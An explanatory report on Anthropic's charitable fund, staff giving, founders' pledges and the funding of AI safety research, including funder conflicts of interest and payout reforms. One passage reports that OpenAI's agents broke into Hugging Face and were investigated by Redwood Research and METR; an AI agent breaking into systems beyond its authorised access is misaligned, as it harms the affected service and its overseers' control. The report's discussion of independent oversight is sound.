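Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding. The low comes from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). The last price is an estimate from two Chinese reports. 钛媒体's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%* gives figures for the morning of 4 December that imply a close of about $121 the day before. 新浪财经's *AI股集体下跌，为啥Anthropic还能逆势涨？* (2026) puts the day's gain at 4.1%.

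The fund alone gained about $44 billion in less than two weeks, nearly five times the Gates Foundation's record annual budget. Nobody could responsibly plan grants around a value that changes so fast. Selling the shares would lock in their value, but the fund has almost as many shares as the 980 million Anthropic sold in its record public offering, so selling quickly would push the price down. The Ford Foundation took 18 years to sell its Ford stock.

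The board may also add another 2% of the company to the fund if the share price rises 50% above the offer price, to $124.50. It may do the same at $186.75, which is 50% higher again, and after each further 50% rise. The first addition would be worth about $45 billion. Each addition would slightly reduce the percentage of the company that other shareholders own.

The shares must close above the price step on at least 90 of the latest 120 trading days, and their average price over the ten trading days before the contribution must also be above it. The shares seem to have first closed above $124.50 on 4 December. If they stayed above that price, the 90th such close would come in mid-April 2027.

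Anthropic compares this arrangement to the pay packages that give technology executives more stock as their companies grow, except that the stock goes to the public. The comparison makes Anthropic look good, since Musk's bonus shares from Tesla came from such a package. But a pay package is a contract, while Anthropic's board can decline each 2% addition. The steps also give the fund's managers a reason to want a higher share price, much as the OpenAI Foundation's warrant does for its directors.

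### A staff gift, step by step

When an employee pledges shares to charity, Anthropic adds new shares of its own. It adds three for every share pledged by longer-serving employees and one for every share pledged by newer ones. TechCrunch's estimate implies an average match of 2.3 to 1, which suggests that about two-thirds of the pledged stock belongs to employees with the three-to-one match.

Suppose an early employee gives 10,000 shares to a donor-advised fund at Daffy, a sponsor that works with Anthropic. The company adds 30,000, so the gift comes to 40,000 shares, worth $3.3 million at the offer price. The money can then get stuck at several points:

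1. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The restriction lasts up to 180 days from 18 November, which is mid-May, and could end sooner after Anthropic reports its results for the first quarter.
2. Once the shares are in the account, the sponsor has to sell them. Sponsors usually do this quickly, but a sponsor that holds on is betting the charity's money on one company.
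3. The employee then has to choose charities and recommend grants, with no deadline.

The last step could take decades. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Adam Nash, Daffy's chief executive, expects AI workers to give faster than earlier donors because they can already see AI's effects. Nash sells donor-advised funds, so he is not neutral, but these funds as a whole do pay out more than a fifth of their assets in a typical year. That average includes accounts that pay out nothing, and the public will not be able to tell whether an Anthropic employee's account is one of them.

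Anthropic has probably not yet issued most of the matching shares. It issued 30.6 million in the first three months of 2026 and almost 28 million more after September, according to 日本時事新聞, while TechCrunch's estimate implies a total of nearly 560 million. Even if Anthropic issued several times as many in other periods, many would remain to be issued.

The matches are still a real cost to Anthropic, which recorded a $2.1 billion expense for them in the first nine months of 2026, about 6% of its operating expenses. Weinberg notes in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that this is a non-cash expense because the company pays in stock. Investors who bought shares in November knew about the programme from the prospectus, so they have little ground to complain.

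### The founders' 80% and the Giving Pledge

The seven founders have each promised to give away 80% of their shares in Anthropic. The securities filing describes the promises as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided when they will give, how much at a time or to whom. A charity can sometimes enforce a donor's signed promise, especially if it has already spent money relying on the promise. The founders have not promised anything to a particular charity, so no one could bring such a case.

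The founders could keep their promise without giving up power. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that each founder keeps a say in the controlling 50.1% vote as long as they hold at least 2% of the ordinary shares they had at the listing. A founder could therefore give away 98% of those shares and still help run the company. The Ford family likewise planned to keep its votes while giving away nearly all its shares. However, Anthropic's trust appoints most of the board, whereas no outside body had such a right at Ford.

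The closest precedent for the founders' pledges is the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010. Billionaires who sign it promise to give away at least half of their wealth, during their lives or in their wills. The pledge is a moral commitment with no legal force, and nobody checks whether signers keep it.

The Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning think tank, reported in *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025) that 32 of the 57 Americans and couples who signed in the first year were still billionaires, and that their combined wealth had nearly quadrupled. Only one living couple, John and Laura Arnold, had given away enough to meet the pledge. Of the 22 American signers who had died, eight had met it. Much of the early signers' giving had gone to private foundations, which may not spend it for many years.

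This record is discouraging, but signers who are still alive have not quite broken their promises, because they can leave the money in their wills. Many signers also gave a good deal, but their remaining shares rose in value faster than they could give them away. The Anthropic pledge avoids that problem because it covers a fraction of the founders' shares, and the number of shares they owe does not grow when the price rises.

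The founders' pledge will also be somewhat easier to check once Anthropic is listed, because officers and directors of listed companies must report gifts of stock to the federal securities regulator within two business days. The public should therefore be able to see when the Amodeis give shares away. But the reports don't have to name the charity, and a gift to a founder's own foundation or donor-advised fund would look like progress before the money had done any good.

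Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told Pollard that few technology executives have "managed to empty the safe". He expects AI donors to be in more of a hurry because they believe their technology brings extreme danger and great promise. That belief could also justify waiting, since a founder who expects AI to transform the world within a few years might reasonably want to see what the world needs afterwards before giving.

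### Charities prepare for the money

Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025, so this would be an increase of about 6%, though the percentage increase could be much larger for a small field.

Observers expect much of the staff money to go to causes popular with effective altruists, including global health, animal welfare and AI safety. In July, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, to $1 billion, and said it expected considerably more money for this kind of work. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, fund Coefficient Giving. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and the couple have moved their stake into a nonprofit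 they have not named.

GiveDirectly has looked for obstacles to growing quickly. It sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, so it has raised investment for a supply of phones, which it offers to recipients for about $15 each. This preparation is sensible because cash transfers can absorb very large sums, whereas a charity that trains nurses or runs clinics has to find staff. Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, warns that spending charitable money well is hard.

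Groups connected to effective altruism have been disappointed before. Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's biggest donors, lost his fortune when his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, and he is serving a 25-year sentence for fraud. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, says that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. Having thousands of Anthropic employees as donors protects a charity if one of them changes their mind, but not if the company's share price crashes, because all their gifts depend on it.

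### Critics on the right and the left

The Trump White House has attacked effective altruism, a movement with which Anthropic's founders and some employees have close ties. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the White House has emphasised the movement's interest in animals and its comparisons between the value of different lives. Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, pointed to a 2010 blog post in which Dario Amodei, then a doctoral student, wrote that an adult's death was "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse than an infant's death".

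Many people find that sentence repellent, but anyone with a limited health budget has to make such comparisons, if only implicitly. The World Health Organization's disease statistics once gave more weight to a year of a young adult's life than to a year of an infant's. The post also explained a personal donation. The objection becomes more serious when the same person may help direct $70 billion or more, because people who weigh lives differently will have no vote on how the fund weighs them.

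On the left, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argued in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) that effective altruism and related movements descend partly from eugenics, and that their concern for the distant future distracts from the harm AI does now. Such origins are a weak reason to reject a malaria grant. The argument about distraction is harder to dismiss, though the first example Anthropic gave for the fund was present-day workers.

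Some critics on the left argue more broadly that the public should tax such fortunes and decide democratically how to spend the money. *Winners Take All* (2018), by Anand Giridharadas, made this case against rich donors in general. Amodei partly agrees. In a January 2026 essay, he warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" and supported progressive taxation as well as philanthropy.

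Defenders reply that taxes and gifts are compatible, and that the founders are offering a larger share of their wealth than any government is likely to take. The philosopher Peter Singer calls the AI fortunes a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty. American tax revenue, by contrast, goes mostly to Americans. Saunders-Hastings's objection to donors who take over shared decisions applies most to a fund that sets policy for displaced American workers, since that is the job of their elected representatives, and least to unconditional cash for very poor people, who can spend it as they like.

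Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, thinks the real test will come when public benefit becomes costly for Anthropic. She describes Silicon Valley as a bubble where people sincerely believe their work is good for humanity, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Other experts quoted there say the company has wide freedom in how it measures its benefit to society. Anthropic has promised a public benefit report, and how much outsiders can learn from it will depend on the measures the company chooses.

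### Gifts that help the company, and political spending

In November Anthropic promised Bay Area nonprofits $50 million, which will pass through an account at the San Francisco Foundation, according to Canelakes. The first $500,000 went to recipients such as a food bank and a winter shelter. In June it promised $150 million for Claude Corps, which places early-career workers at nonprofits to help the organisations use AI. Nonprofits may well benefit, but the programme also teaches future customers to use Anthropic's product. The OpenAI Foundation's unrestricted community grants avoid that conflict of interest.

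Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says at least one founder will also donate to Trump Accounts, a federal savings programme for children. The gift could help poor children, depending on how the founder directs it. It would also please an administration that has been attacking the company, and outsiders cannot know how much that influenced the founder's decision.

Anthropic has separately given $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards. The company says that none of the Anthropic shares in the Public Benefit Fund will pay for lobbying or political giving. This limit is useful, and no law required it of an LLC, but the announcement doesn't specify whether it covers cash from selling the shares. The promise doesn't cover Anthropic's own money or the founders' personal fortunes, which can still go to politics. Anthropic's rivals spend heavily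 too. Leading the Future, a political group that favours lighter regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

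## Who pays for AI safety research and policy work

Some of the money that Anthropic's founders and staff give away will probably go to the AI safety field, the researchers and organisations that work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Part of their job is to find fault with companies like Anthropic. The field has long depended on technology fortunes, especially Dustin Moskovitz's.

### Yearly funding by source

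The best current figures come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which Manifund, a small grantmaking platform, updates regularly. It covers mainly charitable funders, and its totals exclude government funding and AI companies' spending on their own research.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Share of 2026 total | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | 54% | Its own forecast |
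| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | 13% | A guess from partial announcements |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | 11% | A target it has since taken off its website |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 5% | The most it plans to give, including to other causes |
| Astralis Foundation | Not known | $100 million | 5% | A job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | 3% | Published recommendations |
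| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | 2% | Its own forecast |
| Six others, including Schmidt Sciences | $32 million | $93 million | 5% | Mostly estimates |
| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion | | |

Coefficient Giving, which Moskovitz and Cari Tuna mainly fund, was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It supplied $409 million, or 72% of the 2025 total. Manifund calculated the $409 million by adding up two of Coefficient's public grant lists, one of which also covers other catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a narrower 2025 figure of $351 million for technical safety, security and building the field, up from $168 million in 2024. That figure would make Coefficient's 2025 share 69%.

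The fall to 54% in 2026 is less certain. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million of AI grants, but it had not published a list by November. If it gives only $130 million this year, Coefficient's share will be 58%. Some money may also be counted in two rows, because these funders give to one another.

Commitments can also cover several years. Coefficient has promised more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI, and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks AI's progress. The two grants add $138 million to its commitments for 2026 but will provide only about $58 million a year.

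Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which asks part-time recommenders to assess applicants. In the main 2026 round, Tallinn is paying $34.1 million and Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, is paying $29.0 million. An apparent alternative to Coefficient therefore now gets nearly half the money for its largest round from Moskovitz. Coefficient has been finding other donors, and Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026) that in 2025 it directed over $200 million from people other than her and her husband, across all its causes.

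Governments together probably spend only $100 million to $200 million a year on AI safety. Britain's AI Security Institute, probably the best-funded government body in the field, has had a budget of about £66 million (nearly $90 million) a year. Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years. The American programme AI Forge offers universities about $1.5 million per project.

AI companies may well spend more, but mostly on their own staff, and they don't publish the amount. If they employ 500 safety researchers who each cost $1 million a year in pay and computing, they would spend $500 million a year. Their grants to outsiders have been much smaller. A joint fund that several companies set up in 2023 had just over $10 million and appears to be winding down. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised $250 million of computing power over five years for British research on AI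 safety and security. Donations from companies' staff are still small because most Anthropic employees' shares are locked up.

Coefficient's share of funding for 2026 falls to about 40% in a rough estimate that includes governments and companies. But company researchers are a poor substitute for independent ones, and Coefficient still provides most of the money for independent work.

### Ties between the funders and the companies

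In March 2017 Open Philanthropy promised $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was then purely a nonprofit. This was almost a quarter of all the donations the nonprofit ever received. The whole AI safety field was spending about $9 million a year at the time. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said it expected the partnership to do more good than the money itself.

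The announcement also disclosed that OpenAI's Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, according to Fortune (2025), and has since joined Anthropic.

Anthropic raised $124 million in its first investment round, in May 2021. Tallinn led the round, and the other investors included Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and a Swiss nonprofit now called Macroscopic. These four are all on Manifund's list of funders.

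| Person or organisation | Role in funding the field | Tie to an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Main donors to Coefficient | Early stake in Anthropic, now held by a nonprofit |
| Jaan Tallinn | Main donor to SFF | Early investor in Anthropic and DeepMind |
| Eric Schmidt | Co-funder of Schmidt Sciences | Early investor in Anthropic |
| Macroscopic | Plans to give up to $100 million in 2026 | Early investor in Anthropic |
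| Holden Karnofsky | Co-founder of Open Philanthropy | Former OpenAI director; works at Anthropic and is married to its president |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Senior grantmaker at Coefficient | Anthropic director until 2024 |
| Jacob Trefethen | Formerly at Coefficient | Works at the OpenAI Foundation |
| Michael Belinsky | Formerly at Schmidt Sciences | Works at the OpenAI Foundation |

Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in 2025, when it was worth $500 million, according to Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*. Bass (2026), a critic writing on X, claims that the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, holds the shares and that they were worth more than $7.7 billion by September 2026. The couple have not confirmed this, but the figure is plausible because Anthropic's valuation rose about 24-fold between March 2025 and its listing.

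The couple cannot take back money that belongs to a charity, so they no longer stand to get richer from these shares. But a higher share price would still give their chosen charities more to spend. This could influence people who work for those charities, even if they own no shares.

### Disclosures and recusals

The 2017 announcement disclosed a lot for its time. Coefficient Giving also says its staff must report any gift worth more than $50 from a grantee and get approval before accepting outside payments. These rules cover even small gifts to staff, but a main donor's stake in Anthropic is a far bigger conflict of interest.

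Coefficient addressed part of that problem in October 2026. When it invests in a for-profit AI or biosecurity company, it will normally give its shares to a malaria charity immediately, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures will then profit if Coefficient's policy work helps the company. The rule is good, but it covers future investments and does not seem to affect the couple's existing Anthropic shares.

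Some people have given up a position because of a conflict of interest. Jason Matheny, who runs the RAND Corporation, left Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Christiano left the trust a few months later to join the American government's AI safety institute. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that third-party testers have proposed minimum conditions for independence on access to models, payments that depend on results, and recusal.

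Karnofsky's position is harder to resolve. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, wrote that people cannot see Karnofsky as independent because of his wife's stake. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his job at Anthropic had influenced Coefficient's grants, but also found nothing to prevent it. Wikipedia's *Coefficient Giving* still lists him with Moskovitz, Tuna and the chief executive, apparently as directors. If the list is current, he helps oversee the largest funder of Anthropic's critics while working for Anthropic.

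### The FTX Future Fund

For nine months in 2022, the field had a second very large donor. Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX launched the Future Fund in February, planning to give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million. It had only a handful of staff, so it let more than 100 outsiders recommend grants. About $32 million had gone to AI safety by August.

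Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, invested $500 million in Anthropic in spring 2022, far more than its philanthropic arm, the Future Fund, gave to the whole AI safety field.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The Future Fund's staff had resigned the day before, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. Some grantees had already hired people or left jobs because of the promised money.

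Others had received their money but didn't know if they could keep it. American bankruptcy law generally allows an insolvent company's estate to recover, or "claw back", payments from the previous two years if the company got nothing of similar value in return. Gifts meet that condition, so even an honest charity may have to repay one.

Effective Ventures, which housed several effective altruist charities, agreed to return about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano ran, decided to return a $1.25 million grant. The FTX estate demanded that the Center for AI Safety provide records of $6.5 million it had received. A charity that may have to return a grant has to hold money in reserve and pay lawyers, so it can lose the use of the grant long before a court rules.

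Open Philanthropy offered to consider applications from grantees who had lost FTX funding, but it paused most other new commitments for reducing long-term risks while it decided how to respond. Good projects with no connection to FTX therefore had trouble raising money too. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold most of its Anthropic stake in 2024 for $884 million to help repay customers.

A fall in AI shares could cause a similar shock. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI. He asked other people in the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One replied that they had got an estimate of 10% from an AI model and that their own guess would have been higher. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out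 that such a crash would reduce funding for independent scrutiny just as the case for it grew stronger. A crash might also slow AI development and make some of the work less urgent, but companies under financial pressure might cut their own safety teams first.

### How funding can bias a field without instructions

A donor with a stake in an AI company can influence research without telling anyone what to write, because the donor chooses whom to fund and researchers know who pays them.

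A funder's choice of questions matters most, because nobody can see the research that never got a grant. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* cites an analysis of $28 million in technical grants that Open Philanthropy made in 2024, which found that 68% of the money went to tests and benchmarks. Good tests are useful to regulators, but they also help companies show that a model is ready to release. With most of the money going to tests and benchmarks, fewer researchers may ask whether a company should build such models at all. The figure doesn't prove bias, since a funder with no stake could easily have made the same choice.

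Tests of AI models also depend on a small group of funders. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations that AI companies cited in 75 public reports on their models. The companies did 68% of them internally. A few charitable, corporate and government sources paid for much of the rest, and some testers got money from companies whose models they helped to test.

Hiring creates another incentive, because someone who hopes to work at Anthropic may hesitate to criticise it. Coefficient supports MATS, a training programme that takes around 100 people a year and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Some of those jobs are at AI companies. Barnes, who founded METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, writes that METR competes directly with the companies for staff and that its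 fundraising limits whom it can hire.

Fear of losing money can make people censor themselves. In October 2026 SFF withdrew a grant recommendation for the researcher John Wentworth because of public statements it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". The organisation that runs SFF's grant rounds also said it did not want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. Most donors would refuse to fund some kinds of speech, and nothing suggests that SFF was protecting a company. Still, other applicants now know they can lose a grant over what they say in public, and they may not know exactly which statements SFF would object to.

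The risk is greater when a recipient has no other source of funding. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced that several funders had committed more than $30 million to FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, in 2025. But Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* reproduces a record of one Open Philanthropy grant of $28.7 million over three years, made in September 2025. If the announced total includes that grant, Open Philanthropy supplied up to about 95% of it.

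Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026, almost exactly a third of the three-year grant, so the rest presumably comes later. If Coefficient had given nothing to AI safety in 2025, the other funders in Manifund's list would have had to give 3.6 times as much as they did to keep the total the same.

Moskovitz and Tuna have stopped funding whole areas before. In 2024 their foundation, Good Ventures, dropped several kinds of work that Open Philanthropy's staff had been recommending, partly because defending that work took up the couple's attention and hurt their reputation. The affected groups had done nothing wrong and could not appeal.

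### Evidence from companies, drug trials and the NAACP

Nobody seems to have measured whether AI safety groups change what they say after they receive a grant. Economists have done this for other nonprofits. In *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), Marianne Bertrand and colleagues matched grants from the charitable foundations of large American companies with comments that companies and nonprofits sent to federal regulators between 2003 and 2016. They found three patterns:

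- A nonprofit was more likely to comment on the same proposed rule as a company shortly after the company had given it money.
- Its comments were closer in content to the donor's than those of other nonprofits were.
- When a company's grantees commented too, the regulator's discussion of the final rule was more similar to the company's own comments.

Companies may simply choose nonprofits that already agree with them. The researchers reduced this problem by looking at when the grants arrived, but a company could still give money when it learns that a nonprofit is about to help it. Even then, regulators would think the company and the nonprofit were independent of each other.

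In a companion paper, *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), Bertrand and three colleagues found that corporate foundations gave more to charities in a congressional district after its representative joined a committee that mattered to the parent company. They estimated that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving had a political motive, an amount about two and a half times what companies gave through their political action committees.

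Drug research shows how bias can arise even when the methods look sound. Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017) combined 75 papers that had compared industry-funded studies with others. Manufacturer-funded studies were 27% more likely to report favourable results and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. Their methods were no worse by the usual measures, so the bias probably came from choices such as what to compare a drug with and which results to publish.

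In *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), the political scientist Megan Ming Francis used letters and other archival records to trace how the Garland Fund, a small left-wing foundation, dealt with the NAACP, a leading Black civil rights organisation. The NAACP's main campaign in the early 1920s was against lynching and mob violence. The fund's directors cared more about education and labour, and Francis argues that they used the NAACP's need for money to move it in that direction, a process she calls "movement capture". In 1930 the fund promised $100,000 for a legal campaign in which schools were central, though it paid only part of this after the stock market crash.

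The legal historian John Fabian Witt disputes Francis's account, arguing that the NAACP also influenced the fund. James Weldon Johnson, who led the NAACP, sat on the fund's board. The NAACP also had its own reason to try the courts, since southern senators had blocked a federal anti-lynching bill in 1922. The legal campaign eventually led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court decision against segregated schools, so the change of priorities may have been wise. But if Francis is right, a few donors changed the NAACP's priorities without having to order it, against the wishes of Black Americans who wanted protection from violence to come first.

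The corporate studies apply best to the OpenAI Foundation and to any money that Anthropic itself gives. Moskovitz and Tallinn have other interests besides their AI shares, and both began funding AI safety well before Anthropic existed. They therefore resemble the Garland Fund, whose directors had strong opinions about what a movement should do first, more than they resemble a company that wants to influence a regulator.

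### Criticism of the funders' own companies

Several groups have criticised companies that their donors partly own. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, gave Anthropic a C+ in its summer 2025 safety index. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI that surpasses people. SaferAI, which rates companies' safety policies, gave Anthropic 50% for outside replication of its tests because the company's policy does not require it, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

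Anthropic tends to come first in these rankings. It may deserve to, but a field that depended on Anthropic's investors for funding might also rank it first, and the rankings alone cannot show which explanation is right.

The donors' support for work that could make their shares worthless is more telling. Tallinn's published priorities for SFF include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches. Lightcone Commons, another fund that Tallinn and Moskovitz support, takes advice on grants from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want an international ban on building superintelligent AI. Donors who mainly wanted to protect an investment would be unlikely to give them that role. But such work gets a small part of the money, and some groups may keep quiet for fear of losing a grant, so they would not appear on a list of outspoken critics.

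Funding ties could make safety groups too hard on a donor's competitors, as well as too kind to AI companies, which is the usual fear. OpenAI recently brought in Redwood Research and METR to investigate how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI's offices with two METR researchers, according to TNW. Redwood depends heavily on Coefficient, whose main donors have an interest in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, and a harsh report could have helped Anthropic. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, rejects the idea that it favours one company. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he said in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

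### Whether anyone else would have paid

Berger's best argument is that groups like Redwood would not exist without philanthropy. He recalls that people found it very strange when his colleagues took up AI safety about ten years ago. His account fits Reich's discovery argument well, because neither voters nor investors had much reason to pay for work that was unpopular and had uncertain benefits. Governments began setting up their own institutes only in 2023, and they could hire people whom donors had supported for years.

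The handover to government has been slow, though. Berger says government institutes have had trouble keeping staff, but donors are part of the reason. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute. The grant is nearly twice the institute's yearly budget. Irving may do better work with more money and freedom, but his new employer doesn't answer to a minister.

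Money from other sources is increasing. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including MacArthur, Ford, Mellon and Omidyar Network, announced Humanity AI, a coalition that plans to spend $500 million over five years. Spread evenly, that is $100 million a year, about 5% of the 2026 total in Manifund's list. Most of it will probably fund projects on AI's effects on democracy, education, culture and work, so it will do more to broaden the debate about AI than to replace Coefficient's grants for technical research.

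Even these foundations have some ties to the companies. In 2024 Ford bought $5 million of Anthropic shares from the FTX estate and Omidyar Network bought $1.5 million, according to ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*. They hoped to gain some influence over the company. If they kept the shares, their stakes are now worth many times what they paid.

Astralis has gone further to protect its independence. It takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, and says none of its dozen or more donors dominates. If it reaches its target of $100 million this year, it will show that a large fund can operate without the companies' money, although its donors may still own AI shares.

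### The charge that donors steer AI policy

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI advisers across Washington through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon places fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies and pays many of their salaries. Critics said the fellows drew attention from present harms such as discrimination to speculative catastrophes, and that the rules they favoured would protect the leading AI companies from smaller rivals. Horizon replied that it does not tell fellows what to think, and that the offices choose which fellows they take.

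Politico reported that RAND staff had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI in a year when Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million. RAND said that donors do not influence its conclusions. The White House was free to ignore RAND's advice, but Open Philanthropy paid for much of the expertise available to officials who wanted a second opinion. The Gates Foundation had similarly paid for much of the expertise available on the Common Core. Donors did not control whether the order lasted, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

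Bass's accusation is much broader. He argues that Anthropic's rising share price funds groups that spread alarm about AI, that this alarm helps Anthropic win favourable rules, and that METR, which he calls part of "Anthropic's payroll", cannot risk damaging the company. METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free access to models and computing credits. Bass is right that some of the field's donors have gained enormously from Anthropic's growth. But he offers no example of METR softening a finding, and strict rules would also cost Anthropic money.

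One policy fight went against what Bass would predict. In 2024 the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, co-sponsored a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. Anthropic pressed legislators to narrow the bill before giving it cautious support. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. The Center wanted a stricter bill than Anthropic did, but Moskovitz and Tallinn may have preferred the stricter version too. The episode is therefore better evidence that Anthropic did not control the campaign than that donors had no influence on it.

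A researcher could use Bertrand's method to test the charge more thoroughly. In early 2025 the Trump administration received more than 10,000 public comments on its plan for AI. The researcher could compare those from nonprofits that had recently received grants from Coefficient, SFF or an AI company with those from similar nonprofits that had not. Finding out who had funded whom would be the hardest part, because Manifund still has to guess what some funders give.

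## Proposals for making large donors answerable

Some funders don't publish what they give, so nobody can easily check whether donors influence AI safety groups. Congress could require these funders to disclose their giving. But the Musk Foundation already discloses every grant, and press criticism did not change where its money went, so many reformers want more than disclosure. Several of their proposals concern how quickly money must reach working charities.

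### A higher minimum payout

The 5% minimum lets a foundation last forever if its investments do reasonably well. Suppose a foundation has $10 billion, earns 5% a year above inflation, and pays out a fixed share of what it had at the start of each year. The amounts below are in today's money.

| Payout rate | Value after 10 years | After 25 years | After 50 years | Total given in 25 years | Total given in 50 years |
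|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $10.0 billion | $10.0 billion | $10.0 billion | $12.5 billion | $25.0 billion |
| 7% | $8.2 billion | $6.0 billion | $3.6 billion | $13.9 billion | $22.3 billion |
| 10% | $6.0 billion | $2.8 billion | $0.8 billion | $14.5 billion | $18.5 billion |

A higher payout rate mainly changes when charities get the money. Suppose a $10 billion foundation earns 5% a year above inflation. At a 7% payout, it gives $700 million in the first year instead of the $500 million it would give at 5%, but it shrinks by 2% a year. From the 18th year, it gives less each year than it would have at 5%. These results depend heavily on the return. If investments earn only 3% above inflation, even a 5% payout shrinks the foundation to $6 billion in 25 years. If they earn 7% above inflation, the foundation can pay out 7% forever.

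Spending money sooner does more good if it prevents problems that would otherwise grow, such as an epidemic. A higher payout rate would also leave future trustees with less money to control, although it would not give anyone the power to overrule current trustees. Most foundations pay out just over the 5% minimum, so they would probably pay out more if it rose. Their trade associations are likely to oppose an increase because many foundations want to operate indefinitely.

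The bigger problem is that the 7% rule covers only private foundations. It would require nothing more of the OpenAI Foundation, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative or Anthropic's fund, and a founder who disliked the rule could avoid it by setting up a similar organization.

### Deadlines for donor-advised funds

A donor can take a full deduction today for money that then sits in a donor-advised fund indefinitely. Senators Angus King and Charles Grassley proposed deadlines in the U.S. Senate's *Accelerating Charitable Efforts Act* (2021), or ACE Act. Donors would have had a choice of accounts:

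| | 15-year account | 50-year account | Community foundation account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income tax deduction | At once, or for unlisted assets when the sponsor sells them | When the money reaches a charity | Same as the 15-year account |
| Time limit | End of the 14th tax year after the gift | End of the 49th tax year after the gift | None, if the donor's accounts there total $1 million or less, or the account pays out 5% a year |
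| Tax on money left six months later | 50% | 50% | None |

Each gift would have its own deadline, and moving the money to another donor-advised fund would not count as spending it. Under such a law, an Anthropic employee who gave shares in 2027 and took the deduction immediately could recommend grants until the end of 2041. The sponsor would owe the 50% tax on any of that gift it still held in the middle of 2042.

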